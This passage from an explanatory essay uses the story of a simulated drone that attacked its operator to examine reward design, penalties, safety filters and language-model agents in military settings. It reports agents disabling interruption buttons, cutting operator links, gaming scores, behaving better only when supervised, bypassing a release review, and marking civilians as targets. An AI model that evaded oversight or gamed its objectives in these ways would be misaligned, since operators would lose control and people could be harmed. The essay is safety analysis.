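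Lenat gave Eurisko a good deal of help, however. He checked the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes, and he credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to the program. The fleet was also legal, although the organisers disliked it. They changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko won again, and they told Lenat they would end the tournaments if it won a third time.

One of Eurisko's rules of thumb also exploited the program's system for assigning credit. Eurisko gave each rule a value, which rose when the rule produced useful ideas. Johnson describes a rule that did nothing useful but kept gaining value by searching for the most valuable new ideas and entering its own name as their creator.

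### Exploits aimed at the overseer

The catalogue contains nothing quite like Hamilton's drone, which attacks the person who oversees it. The agent fools a human judge in only one of the 62 entries, the robot hand, and it never disables a person or stops one from intervening. In five other entries, the judge is a trained model that gives points for things like barely missing a target. GenProg did destroy a file that the check on its work depended on.

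The remaining case of this kind should worry weapons testers. To limit how fast digital organisms could reproduce, a researcher measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms left the test intact but evolved to recognise it and stay inactive during it. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some of them passed by luck.

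Examples of agents disabling human control come mainly from experiments built to look for them, such as the off-switch room and Riedl and Harrison's red button. Leike and colleagues also built a room to test whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. The off-switch room does show that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to disable human control when the button for doing so is a few moves away.

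Such cases are rare elsewhere partly because agents seldom get the chance. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent in a sealed simulator cannot alter the rule that scores it. It also cannot attack a person who exists only outside the simulator. One entry comes from research on human intervention in training, where an agent playing the game *Road Runner* killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. The catalogue records no attempt to escape the human. A simulator with a destructible ground station would give the drone an opportunity that almost none of these agents had.

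### Why the catalogue gives no rate

Nobody can use the catalogue to calculate how often training goes wrong, because it leaves out the training runs in which nothing went wrong. Its 62 cases would mean that about 6% of projects produced one if they came from 1,000 projects, but only 0.06% if they came from 100,000. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced the catalogue, combined existing lists, invited readers to submit more examples, and accepted only behaviour that was clearly a hack. According to a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, recent publicity had brought in new submissions, so the number of entries depends partly on how much attention the catalogue got.

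The list could also understate the problem, since it includes only exploits that someone noticed and reported. A military team that found one in a classified simulator would probably not submit it.

Estimating how likely a drone is to learn to remove its operator would require different evidence. Researchers would have to train the same drone many times in a simulator with a removable operator, using different random numbers each time, and report how many of the drones learned to remove the operator. They would also have to repeat the experiment with the vetoes switched off, to find out how often a drone hits its own ground station when there are no vetoes to avoid.

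## Penalties, forbidden actions and automatic overrides

In Colonel Hamilton's story, the trainers responded to the drone's attack on its operator by changing the score. The War Zone quotes what they taught the drone: "You're gonna lose points if you do that". The size of the penalty and what it covered would determine whether it protected the operator and whether the drone then attacked the communication tower.

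### A penalty for the operator but not the tower

In the ten-target mission, the drone scores 7 by obeying and 9 by killing its operator at the start. If the simulator deducts P points for the killing, the attack scores 9 − P, which is still higher than obeying while P is below 2. With a penalty of 5, killing the operator scores 4, and training discourages it. But destroying the tower also ends the vetoes, also uses one missile and carries no penalty. It scores 9 against 7 for obeying, so both halves of the story follow from the same arithmetic.

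The trainers could then penalise the attack on the tower or use a different kind of rule. The table gives the drone's score in the ten-target mission under five rules. The last column assumes the drone can fly behind a ridge without losing time or fuel.

| Rule | Obeying | Killing the operator | Destroying the tower | Flying out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points off for killing the operator | 7 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
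| 5 points off for either attack | 7 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 points off for losing the operator by any means | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The weapon cannot fire at the operator or the tower | 7 | Impossible | Impossible | 10 |
| The weapon cannot fire unless a person keeps renewing a signal | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalising the loss of the operator, however it happens, covers all three escapes. The drone would also lose points when an enemy jammed the link, which would give it a reason to protect the link. But the rule does not penalise a drone that stays in contact and sends misleading pictures, or announces more strikes than the operator has time to consider.

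### How large the penalty has to be

Deducting points for friendly losses may not be enough to protect the operator. In the TigerClaw battle, Waytowich and colleagues made the loss of a friendly unit cancel the destruction of one enemy unit. If the operator counted as one such unit, killing the operator would score 8, still more than the 7 for obeying. If the simulator counted a ground station's crew of three as three units, the attack would score only 6. A programmer's choice about how to draw a ground station on the map could therefore determine which action scores higher.

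The penalty also has to grow with the mission. With N targets, a veto rate of v and an attack that uses up k targets, obedience scores higher only if

P > vN − k

If the operator vetoes 30% of targets and the attack means destroying one fewer target, the penalty must exceed 2 points to deter the attack on a ten-target mission, 11 on a forty-target mission and 29 on a hundred-target mission. A team that tried a 5-point penalty on ten-target missions would get an obedient drone. If the team then retrained the drone on hundred-target missions with the same penalty, attacking would score 94 points and obeying would score 70.

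Discounting limits this growth, because the drone loses the penalty points at once and collects the extra points later. With γ at 0.999 and targets a hundred steps apart, a penalty of 2.2 points is enough to deter the attack however long the mission lasts. With γ at 0.9999, the penalty must be about 29 points. Delaying the deduction weakens it. At 0.999, the attack gains 0.99 points over a ten-target mission before any penalty. If the simulator deducts points for friendly losses only at the end, a thousand steps later, a 2-point penalty is discounted to 0.74 and the attack still raises the drone's discounted score.

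A designer could try to prevent a forbidden action by deducting a very large number of points for it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested such penalties in Atari video games in *Trial without Error*. They defined a catastrophe in *Pong* as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in *Road Runner* as dying on the first level. In both games the penalty was larger than the best total score any of their agents achieved, so the points gained through a catastrophe could never make up for it. Agents that faced the penalty caused far fewer catastrophes than agents that didn't, but the rate never appeared to reach zero.

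In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues traced the problem to forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept varying between about one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting forbidden moves only when the team ended the training and made it always take its most probable action. Freezing a drone's policy before use would also stop the forgetting, but engineers could freeze it when the probability of a forbidden action was high, so testers would have to examine the exact version that goes into the aircraft.

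Some training code also shrinks large penalties. For *Space Invaders*, Saunders and colleagues used an algorithm that cut every reward to +1 or −1. If a team trained a drone with it, a million-point penalty for killing the operator would shrink to one point, and the attack would again score 8.

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious to do its job. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained small simulated robots to cross an arena without colliding. They compared their method with one that deducts points for closing in on an obstacle or another robot. In one of the hardest settings, with three robots and four obstacles, only 11% of the robots trained with those deductions reached their goals, because every route passed close to something. The robots still collided in 44% of episodes. A drone that lost points for approaching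 its ground station might likewise fail to return to a base next to the station.

### A limit in place of a price

A penalty only subtracts points, so a policy that maximises the expected score will still choose an action that risks the penalty whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. If the penalty for killing the operator is 1,000 points, the drone should still take a one-point strike that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing the operator, since the expected loss is only half a point.

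Researchers can instead limit how often, on average, a given event happens and train the drone to maximise its score within that limit. A common method automatically raises the penalty while violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. In the hundred-target mission, the penalty would rise past 29 without anyone having to calculate that number. For this method to work, though, the penalty must be able to rise high enough. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety filter alongside the policy that the filter corrects. In a test that cut the maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value, the system became less safe and its worst moments became more harmful.

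*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a limit on an average still permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit is one dead operator per thousand missions. A drone could kill its operator in one mission per thousand, raise its average score from 7 to 7.002 and stay within the limit. Over 10,000 missions it would kill ten operators. The paper argues that where a single failure is unacceptable, its permitted probability must be exactly zero. Even a zero limit on operator deaths would leave the tower unprotected.

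### Places the weapon cannot fire on

A geofence like the one The War Zone suggested limits what the drone can do regardless of its score, so it works at any mission length and veto rate.

The simplest version deletes forbidden shots from the drone's list of possible actions. Langlois and Everitt give a formula that does this and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions. Suppose the policy gives 60% to firing at a missile site, 30% to waiting and 10% to firing at the tower. If firing at the tower is forbidden, the probability of firing at the missile site rises to 67% and the probability of waiting rises to 33%.

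Keeping the aircraft itself out of an area takes more calculation, because it has to slow down or turn before it reaches the edge. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) limits how fast a spacecraft may approach another that it must inspect without hitting. The maximum closing speed is √(2ad), where a is the maximum deceleration and d is the remaining distance. Under the same rule, a drone that could slow by 5 metres per second every second could approach a boundary 1,000 metres away at no more than 100 metres per second.

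A no-fire list protects only the places on it, and it may omit something the operator's link depends on, such as a relay aircraft or the tower's generator. The ground station may have moved since someone entered its coordinates. A permitted target may be so close to the tower that the blast destroys both. The list also doesn't stop the drone from flying out of contact. The designers could instead allow shots only at listed targets, which would close most of these gaps, but then the drone couldn't attack a mobile launcher that had moved.

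The timing of the list also matters. If the designers include it in the simulator from the start, a shot at the tower never earns extra points, so training does not favour it. If they add it after training, a policy that has learned the attack will keep flying to the tower and trying to fire. A tester would probably notice, but the drone would waste fuel and time. *FAITH* reports a milder version of this problem. Its policy scored worse when trained without the filter's corrections because it had not adapted to them.

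### An override outside the policy

The last rule in the table gives the final decision to separate software, which checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces any unsafe one before it is carried out. Engineers call this run-time assurance, or a safety filter. Some versions switch to a simple backup controller at the last moment. Others make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system within its limits. For a drone, the backup could be to hold fire whenever no living operator is able to object, and the small change could be a slight turn that keeps the radio mast in view.

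Oh and colleagues prove that such a filter need not reduce performance, although engineers have long suspected that it must. They assume a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the set of states from which it can always avoid failure. If the agent trains and operates with this filter, it never fails, learning methods that would converge without the filter still converge, and the best policy with the filter scores as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

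They tested the idea on a simulated car in two driving tasks, with five training runs each. One filter simulated the car's next moves to check that it could still come to a safe stop, and it allowed no violations. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two common methods that don't use a filter. Cars trained with filters scored as well as or better than those trained without them.

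The simulation check works because a stationary car is safe. The weapon's equivalent of stopping is to hold fire, which it can do at any time before launch. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a filter that keeps it in radio contact would have to plan the turn back before the signal faded.

The proof covers only the failures that the designers define, and it applies to loopholes as much as to good tactics. If the filter prevents only the operator's death, the best policy it allows is to fly behind the ridge, which scores 10, or, if there is no ridge, to destroy the tower, which scores 9. If the filter also protected the tower, the drone could still fly behind the ridge. The best score drops to 7 only when "failure" includes firing while nobody can object. With a narrower filter, a better training algorithm would make the drone more dangerous, because the algorithm would be more likely to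 find what the filter leaves out.

Limits can also conflict. Dunlap and colleagues enforce nine at once, including limits on speed, battery charge and the direction of the sensor. Another forbids the spacecraft from being on a course that would lead to a collision within 500 seconds if its thrusters failed. When no action satisfies all nine, their filter relaxes those that the designers have marked as less important. A drone might have to choose between staying in contact and staying out of range of an enemy missile. Its designers would have to decide beforehand which limit to relax, and if they choose contact, the drone must hold fire until contact is restored.

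### What agents learn beside an override

An agent that trains with an override may come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, which was partly funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory. (Nathaniel Hamilton, the lead author, is not the colonel.) They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In the docking tasks, the override enforced speed limits that tightened as the craft approached. They then tested each trained agent 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off.

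Agents sometimes became dependent on the override, and whether they did varied with the random numbers used in training. In the clearest case, agents trained with PPO alongside one kind of override docked in 92% of tests with the override on and 34% with it off. Another kind, which checked each action against a safety boundary calculated in advance, gave better results. The table shows these results for PPO in the two-dimensional docking task.

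| Training set-up | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Overrides per test | Violations per test, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No override, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Override | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Override, penalty each time it acts | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Override, its actions logged as the agent's own | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

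Agents trained with the override but without a penalty needed it in about two thirds of their steps. When it was switched off, they still docked nearly as often but broke the speed limits 155 times per attempt. Penalizing each override during training cut this to about one violation per attempt.

The bottom row is consistent with the suspicion that logging the action carried out, which suits Q-learning, damages PPO's updates. These PPO agents never docked, and with the override off they broke a limit in nearly every one of the roughly 18 steps before the test ended. On the pendulum, soft actor-critic learned well from the same kind of log. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the override left the PPO agents too little room to explore, so the log may not be the only cause. Their comparison of the two algorithms is of little use for docking, because soft actor-critic hardly ever docked in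 any set-up.

Gadipudi and colleagues found a much more severe dependence. Robots trained with soft actor-critic behind a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. The filter had turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the algorithm credited those proposals with the correction's good results. It had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of escaping them. When the team trained robots only on the actions carried out, and had them copy the filter's corrections in thousands of invented near-collisions, the robots no longer collided in that setting. The team also flew small quadcopters using this method, and 17 of 18 flights were free of contact.

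Dependence on an override isn't inevitable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and less and less as training went on. The early episodes still ended when the car strayed too far from its path, so the filter probably didn't hide all the consequences of bad driving.

If strikes go ahead unless the operator objects, a drone that relies on those objections would be dangerous even if it never attacked anyone on its own side. It might never have learned to avoid proposing bad strikes if the operator had blocked them all in training. When an enemy jammed the link, the drone would carry out the strikes that the operator used to block.

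Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward matters more to training than an override does. This is compatible with Saunders and colleagues' findings, because even the best penalised agents in the docking table broke a limit about once per attempt. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that when a team removed both an override and its penalty and relied on a reward for stability, deviations roughly doubled for a cart balancing a pole and tripled for a quadcopter. The reward improves the agent's behaviour, but a weapon that must never fire at its operator still needs the override.

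### Charging for vetoes, or paying for them

In all of these experiments, the override was code that the agent could not reach, so a penalty for each override was harmless. Other researchers have extended the penalty to human interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene. In a simulator where the drone can kill that person, the same penalty adds to the drone's incentive to kill them.

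Suppose the drone loses a point for each veto in the ten-target mission. Obeying then scores 4 points instead of 7, while killing the operator still scores 9, so the penalty for the killing would have to exceed 5 points instead of 2. If the drone can predict which strikes the operator will refuse, it can avoid proposing them and score 7 again. But if the operator refuses for reasons the drone can't detect, such as a friendly patrol its sensors miss, it can avoid the veto penalty only by getting rid of the operator. This kind of penalty ended the docking agents' dependence, but it could increase the drone's incentive to remove its operator.

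The designers could do the reverse and pay the drone for each strike it gives up, much as Carey compensated his robot for shutting down. If it receives c points per veto, obedience scores higher than an attack when

c > 1 − k/(vN)

For ten targets, c must exceed two thirds of a point, and for a hundred, 0.97. With a full point per veto, the obedient drone scores N and the attacker N − k, so obeying scores higher at every mission length, which a fixed penalty cannot ensure. But if the drone can fly out of contact without losing points, obeying and escaping score the same, and any additional benefit from escaping makes it score higher.

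It is also hard to calculate how many points the drone should get for a vetoed strike. If a missile hits only 70% of the time, the strike was worth 0.7 points, so giving the drone a full point would make a veto better than a shot. The drone with four missiles and ten equal targets loses almost no points to vetoes, so almost any compensation is too much. Even if the compensation is exactly right, the drone has no reason to learn which strikes are bad.

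### A filter that copies the operator

Saunders and colleagues also tested a safeguard that would keep working after the operator's death. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic move. A neural network then learned to imitate those decisions and took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. The agent also lost points for each blocked move.

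Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the network overseeing them, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, where they were forbidden to shoot their own defensive barriers. The *Pong* network even stopped an agent that had earlier earned points for entering the forbidden zone. In *Road Runner*, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, though one agent defeated an early version of the learned filter.

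A drone could carry a filter like this, separate from its policy and trained on its operator's past vetoes, so that destroying the tower would not end the refusals. In a ten-target mission, the attack would leave the drone nine targets. A filter that copied the operator perfectly would let it strike 70% of them, for a score of 6.3 against 7 for obeying. The attack scores higher than obeying if the filter misses more than about 26% of the forbidden strikes, or more than 2.4% in a hundred-target mission. If the drone could fly out of contact without losing any targets, any miss would make doing so score higher than obeying.

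Such a filter also works only when a last-moment correction is enough to prevent the catastrophe, and Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes of that kind. Holding fire prevents a shot at the tower, but no last-moment correction helps if the drone left the ground station undefended ten minutes earlier and an enemy missile is about to hit it.

The rarer the forbidden act, the more human labour the training takes. In *Pong*, the network needed about 120 examples of blocked moves. One observation in 166 was such a move, and the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, so the work took roughly four hours. If the agent had already been careful and attempted a blocked move only once in 100,000 observations, the same training would have taken 110 days.

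An operator who refuses 30% of strikes would produce 120 examples in 400 decisions, which would take less than seven hours at a minute each. Attacks on the tower would be much rarer. If the drone happened to carry out a six-step attack once in 15,625 tries, collecting 120 examples would mean watching continuously for about 17 days at the speed of the *Pong* experiment. A trained filter is therefore better suited to blocking the strikes an operator refuses every day, and a fixed rule in the firing circuit is better suited to protecting the operator and the tower.

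## Weapons agents built on language models

A drone trained from scratch has to hit its ground station by accident before it can learn that doing so stops the vetoes. A language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, including manuals, news reports and war novels, would not need the accident. It could infer from a short description that a radio mast carries the operator's orders and that destroying the mast would stop them. But developers train most commercial models to refuse requests that would hurt people, so a weapon that used such a model might find the attack sooner and still be less likely to carry it out.

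Some invented rates show how these two effects could combine. In 64,000 battles, a drone acting at random might complete a six-step attack only about four times. A language model that planned the attack in one battle in a thousand would carry it out about 64 times. If its reluctance to hurt people cut that rate to one battle in a million, there would be a 94% chance that the attack never happened. Training can't reinforce something the model never does, so the reluctance could protect the operator even if it were imperfect.

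It might not protect the radio link, though. A drone could cut the link by flying behind a ridge or destroying an unmanned relay, and neither would hurt anyone on its own side. Even without training on a score, a language model could also act against its operator if its written instructions were to destroy missile sites and it worked out that the operator was preventing this.

### The interruption room as text

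The closest experiments use the small grid puzzles that DeepMind published in 2017, including the one where a button disables an interruption. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned nine of these puzzles into text. Each grid becomes a block of characters, with A for the agent and I for the tile where an interruption can freeze it. At every step the model sees the grid and its last four steps, writes out its reasoning, and chooses up, down, left or right. Çağatan and Zhao left the goal, the points and what makes a move unsafe out of the prompt because the models might have read about the puzzles in training and could repeat the safe answer from memory.

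They tested four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese company Alibaba, over 100 episodes and five random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices). Each episode lasted at most 50 steps, half the original limit. The table gives the averages for the interruption room. The hidden score, which the model never receives, measures the behaviour the room's designers wanted.

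| Model | Points earned | Hidden safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

We cannot tell from these scores how often a model pressed the button. A model that wanders for 50 steps without reaching the goal scores −50, and GPT-4.1-mini got exactly that score in every episode under two of the five seeds, probably because it was lost rather than resisting interruption. A high score is ambiguous too, because an agent that presses the button and then reaches the goal earns 38, only four points less than it would by the direct route.

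Qwen3-235B-Thinking seems to have taken the direct route, which earns 42 at best. If the hidden score leaves out episodes that ended in an interruption, about half the episodes earned 41 points and the rest lost 50, which would average about −4, close to the −1.6 the model earned. So it left the button alone and did not avoid the interruptions, as a safe agent should. But Çağatan and Zhao found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile deliberately and, after the interruption, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

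A drone that left the communication tower alone because it mistook the tower for a chimney would pass the same kind of test. Better sensors or a fuller briefing could correct the mistake, and the drone might then attack the tower. A real weapon's instructions would also state its mission, and stating the mission can change a model's behaviour considerably. In the Boat Race room, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

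### A model that went for the button

An experiment from April 2026 gave models more information about five of the rooms, and one of the models went for the button. Víctor Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described each room's layout and how its actions worked, presumably including what the button did, but never said which actions were unsafe. (He is a researcher in Madrid, not the senator who wrote to Hegseth.)

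General-purpose models can act to avoid being stopped without any training in the task, as Gallego's runs with Claude show. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was initially instructed to navigate to the target efficiently, yet in all three set-ups without safety feedback it took the longer route over the button and scored 38. In one series of runs it pressed the button on each of its first three attempts, whereas the A2C agent of 2017 learned to press it in a training run of a million steps.

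It is less clear that the button helped Claude. One of the rules Claude later wrote for itself mentions "zero-step failures". In one round of a set-up where Claude otherwise always pressed the button, interruptions ended every run. They may have come before Claude could reach the button, in which case the detour lost four points with no benefit.

Gallego then added a one-bit warning that a step had been dangerous. In this room, the warning came whenever Claude stepped on the button. After three attempts, Claude wrote itself a rule to avoid the button's cell and treat the interruption tile as safe. It then took the direct route and scored 42. Gallego did not change the model's internal numbers, so the lesson is entirely in a short text that a person can read and correct. Claude still learned to avoid the button when half of its safe steps also produced a warning. Gallego did not test missed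 warnings, which he expects to do more harm.

The results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash are harder to interpret. It seldom pressed the button with or without the warnings, and its median score was 13 or 14 in every set-up. The samples were also small, with three series of nine attempts for each model and set-up.

For a drone, a written rule could have an advantage over a points penalty, because a language model might infer the purpose behind a warning. The model could respond to a warning about an attack on the operator by writing "leave the operator's control intact", which would also cover the tower and the ridge. But Claude's rule was about one cell on a grid, and Gallego says such rules cover only the failures an agent has already experienced. If the drone wrote "never fire at the operator", it could still destroy the tower, as Hamilton's drone did after its trainers added the first penalty.

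Gallego also wrote an office version of the room, in which the model has to release software and can either submit it to a review that halts the release half the time or bypass the review. With a fixed prompt and no feedback, Claude and Gemini bypassed the review in all five runs of the final round, under every seed. With the danger warnings, both accepted the review. Claude also accepted the review when it could reflect only on its score, while Gemini usually kept bypassing it.

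### Training on the score

Çağatan and Zhao also trained language models by reinforcement learning to find out whether rewards would make them safer. They used four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained the models in the Absent Supervisor, Boat Race, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift rooms, but not in the interruption room, so we cannot tell from these runs whether rewards would teach a language model to press the button.

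The training method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and makes the moves from the above-average runs more likely. Çağatan and Zhao compared four runs at a time. Suppose that in three runs of the ten-target mission the drone obeys and scores 7, and in the fourth it removes its operator and scores 9. The average is 7.5, so training strengthens the moves in the fourth run and weakens those in the others. GRPO compares total scores, so a veto counts against an obedient run no matter how the log records it. A language model trained this way should therefore respond to vetoes much as a PPO drone would. But if the drone obeys in all four runs, it learns nothing about attacking its operator.

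Of the rooms used in training, Absent Supervisor is the most relevant to a drone that can lose contact with its operator. The agent loses points for taking a shortcut across a certain tile only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always deducts them. Two of the three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 25 points, with a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 points, with a hidden score of about 25, although training stopped before it had fully settled.

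The larger model may have a worse habit than its scores suggest. In Gallego's version of this room, the shortcut earns 47 points without the supervisor and 17 with one, while going round the tile always earns 41. If the values were the same here and the supervisor was present half the time, a model that always took the shortcut would average 32 points. To reach 40, it would have to go round the tile in most supervised episodes. The larger model's two scores differ by 15 points, which is what we would expect if it took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. These figures suggest that it had begun to behave better under supervision, although Çağatan and Zhao treat its behaviour as the same failure they saw in smaller models. A drone that behaved better only under supervision could obey its operator throughout testing and ignore the rules when the link failed.

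In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. All four models learned to step back and forth on a single tile. The two larger ones earned about 22 points this way, with hidden scores near zero. Completing laps, as the designers wanted, could have earned the most points, about 50 on either measure.

In Island Navigation, most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and lost fewer points than wandering about. The 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal in one run. Models of every size did well in Distributional Shift, in which the layout changes between training and testing.

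Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. They argue that a model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward and stops looking for anything better. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because before training the models scored about −50 in Absent Supervisor, which is what an agent scores if it wanders until time runs out. Still, the failures were hard to correct. Giving credit to individual steps made no difference in the two rooms where they tried it. In Absent Supervisor, neither a prompt that encouraged exploration nor a longer record of past moves prevented the shortcut. A small bonus for varied choices did not help either, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent.

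This tendency to settle early could protect an operator or endanger one. A language model whose first idea is to fly to the missile sites and accept the vetoes might keep scoring 7 and never try cutting the link, which scores 9. But if its first idea is to cut the link, just as Claude's first idea was to press the button, the higher score would reinforce that plan from the start.

### Battle plans that a commander approves

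The Army Research Laboratory has put a language model in charge of the brigade in TigerClaw, the river-crossing battle in which the laboratory had earlier trained artificial commanders. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of all the units and their positions. The model wrote a plan with one order for each friendly unit. A person looked at the plan on a map, asked for changes in ordinary language and approved the final version. Each unit then followed its order for the whole battle.

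Goecks and Waytowich used the scoring rule that the earlier commanders had trained on, but only to evaluate the plans. They did not use the scores to update the model, so it could not learn that a human was lowering its score. No one intervened after the battle began. The set-up works like approval-required control with a single approval for the entire mission.

Human involvement raised the score here, whereas in Hamilton's story it lowered it. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two pieces of feedback throughout, one of which was an instruction for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. With that feedback, the best version scored an average of 3.4% less than a human expert. Even without feedback, the version that received only text outscored the trained commanders on average, the strongest of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles. A model trained on this score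 would gain by keeping an adviser who gave such helpful feedback, but a human commander who forbade an attack to spare a village would still lower the score.

The plans also lost more friendly units than the trained commanders did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because the model gave each unit only one order, while the trained commanders could react throughout the battle. Their result is a reason to let a model issue new orders during the fighting, but a commander would then need a way to stop those orders.

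Language models have since entered regular military use. Computer Weekly reports that Claude, paired with the Pentagon's Maven software, became a daily tool across most of the US military, and that Anthropic drew a "red line" in February 2026 against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argues that such red lines set a low bar and distract from the tools that AI companies are already helping to build, which select, prioritise and validate targets for people to approve. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that people debating weapons no human can stop may overlook the language models that armed forces are already adopting.

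Some companies want language-model agents to control the vehicles too. Scout AI, a US defence company founded in 2024, advertises software that coordinates mixed fleets of unmanned vehicles. The company promises that the software can work with degraded communications and that it "keeps the human at the center". Those promises conflict when the link fails completely, and the software's response depends on whether it treats the lack of a human response as permission to act. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States has to use AI in defence to stay competitive. According to TechSpot, he also points out that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

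### Targets in drone footage

A model's training against harming people might protect an operator, but how much depends on how well that training holds up in a military setting. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked models to mark military targets in pictures from attack and observation drones. Most of the pictures showed a computer-generated battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the tests covered 14 models from eight developers.

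Every model marked targets at least some of the time. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of cases. Presenting the task as a video game in the prompt raised the rate from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

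In a second test, the models reported whether people were visible in a drone's pictures. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then received pictures of the aftermath. Most models kept reporting after the pictures showed casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. The models that had stopped usually continued when the task was presented as a game.

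Vals measured the models' willingness to find targets, not their accuracy or their compliance with the law of war. It did not ask them to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. The tests Vals describes involve no operator who vetoes a strike, so they are not evidence that a model would resist a veto. According to EconoTimes, Vals considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting because they are too slow and too demanding for a drone's onboard computer. Vals was also concerned that people could use the models to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train smaller targeting systems on the labels. Such a system could recognise a target such as a radio mast without having the larger model's tendency to refuse tasks that could hurt people.

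The effect of the video-game prompt matters for Hamilton's story because it all takes place in a simulator. A model that trains in one may treat the operator as a character in a game, and the simulator's prompts might even describe the operator that way. The model's reluctance to kill could then be weakest during training, when attacking the operator would earn points and could become a habit. The model would still have that habit if developers later installed it in an aircraft.

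War games give some reason to doubt that models stay restrained in simulations. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games they played and never chose any of the eight ways to back down. The researcher who ran the games was surprised at how readily the models said one thing and did another, an ability that would help a drone that needed its operator's approval.

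A weapons developer would have to weaken the refusals in any case, because a targeting drone that marked a target in only 6% of cases would be of little use. The developer would want the model to attack enemy soldiers but still refuse to attack its own side. It is an open question whether training can remove the reluctance to attack enemies and leave the reluctance to attack its own side intact, and neither the gridworld studies nor the Vals tests address it.
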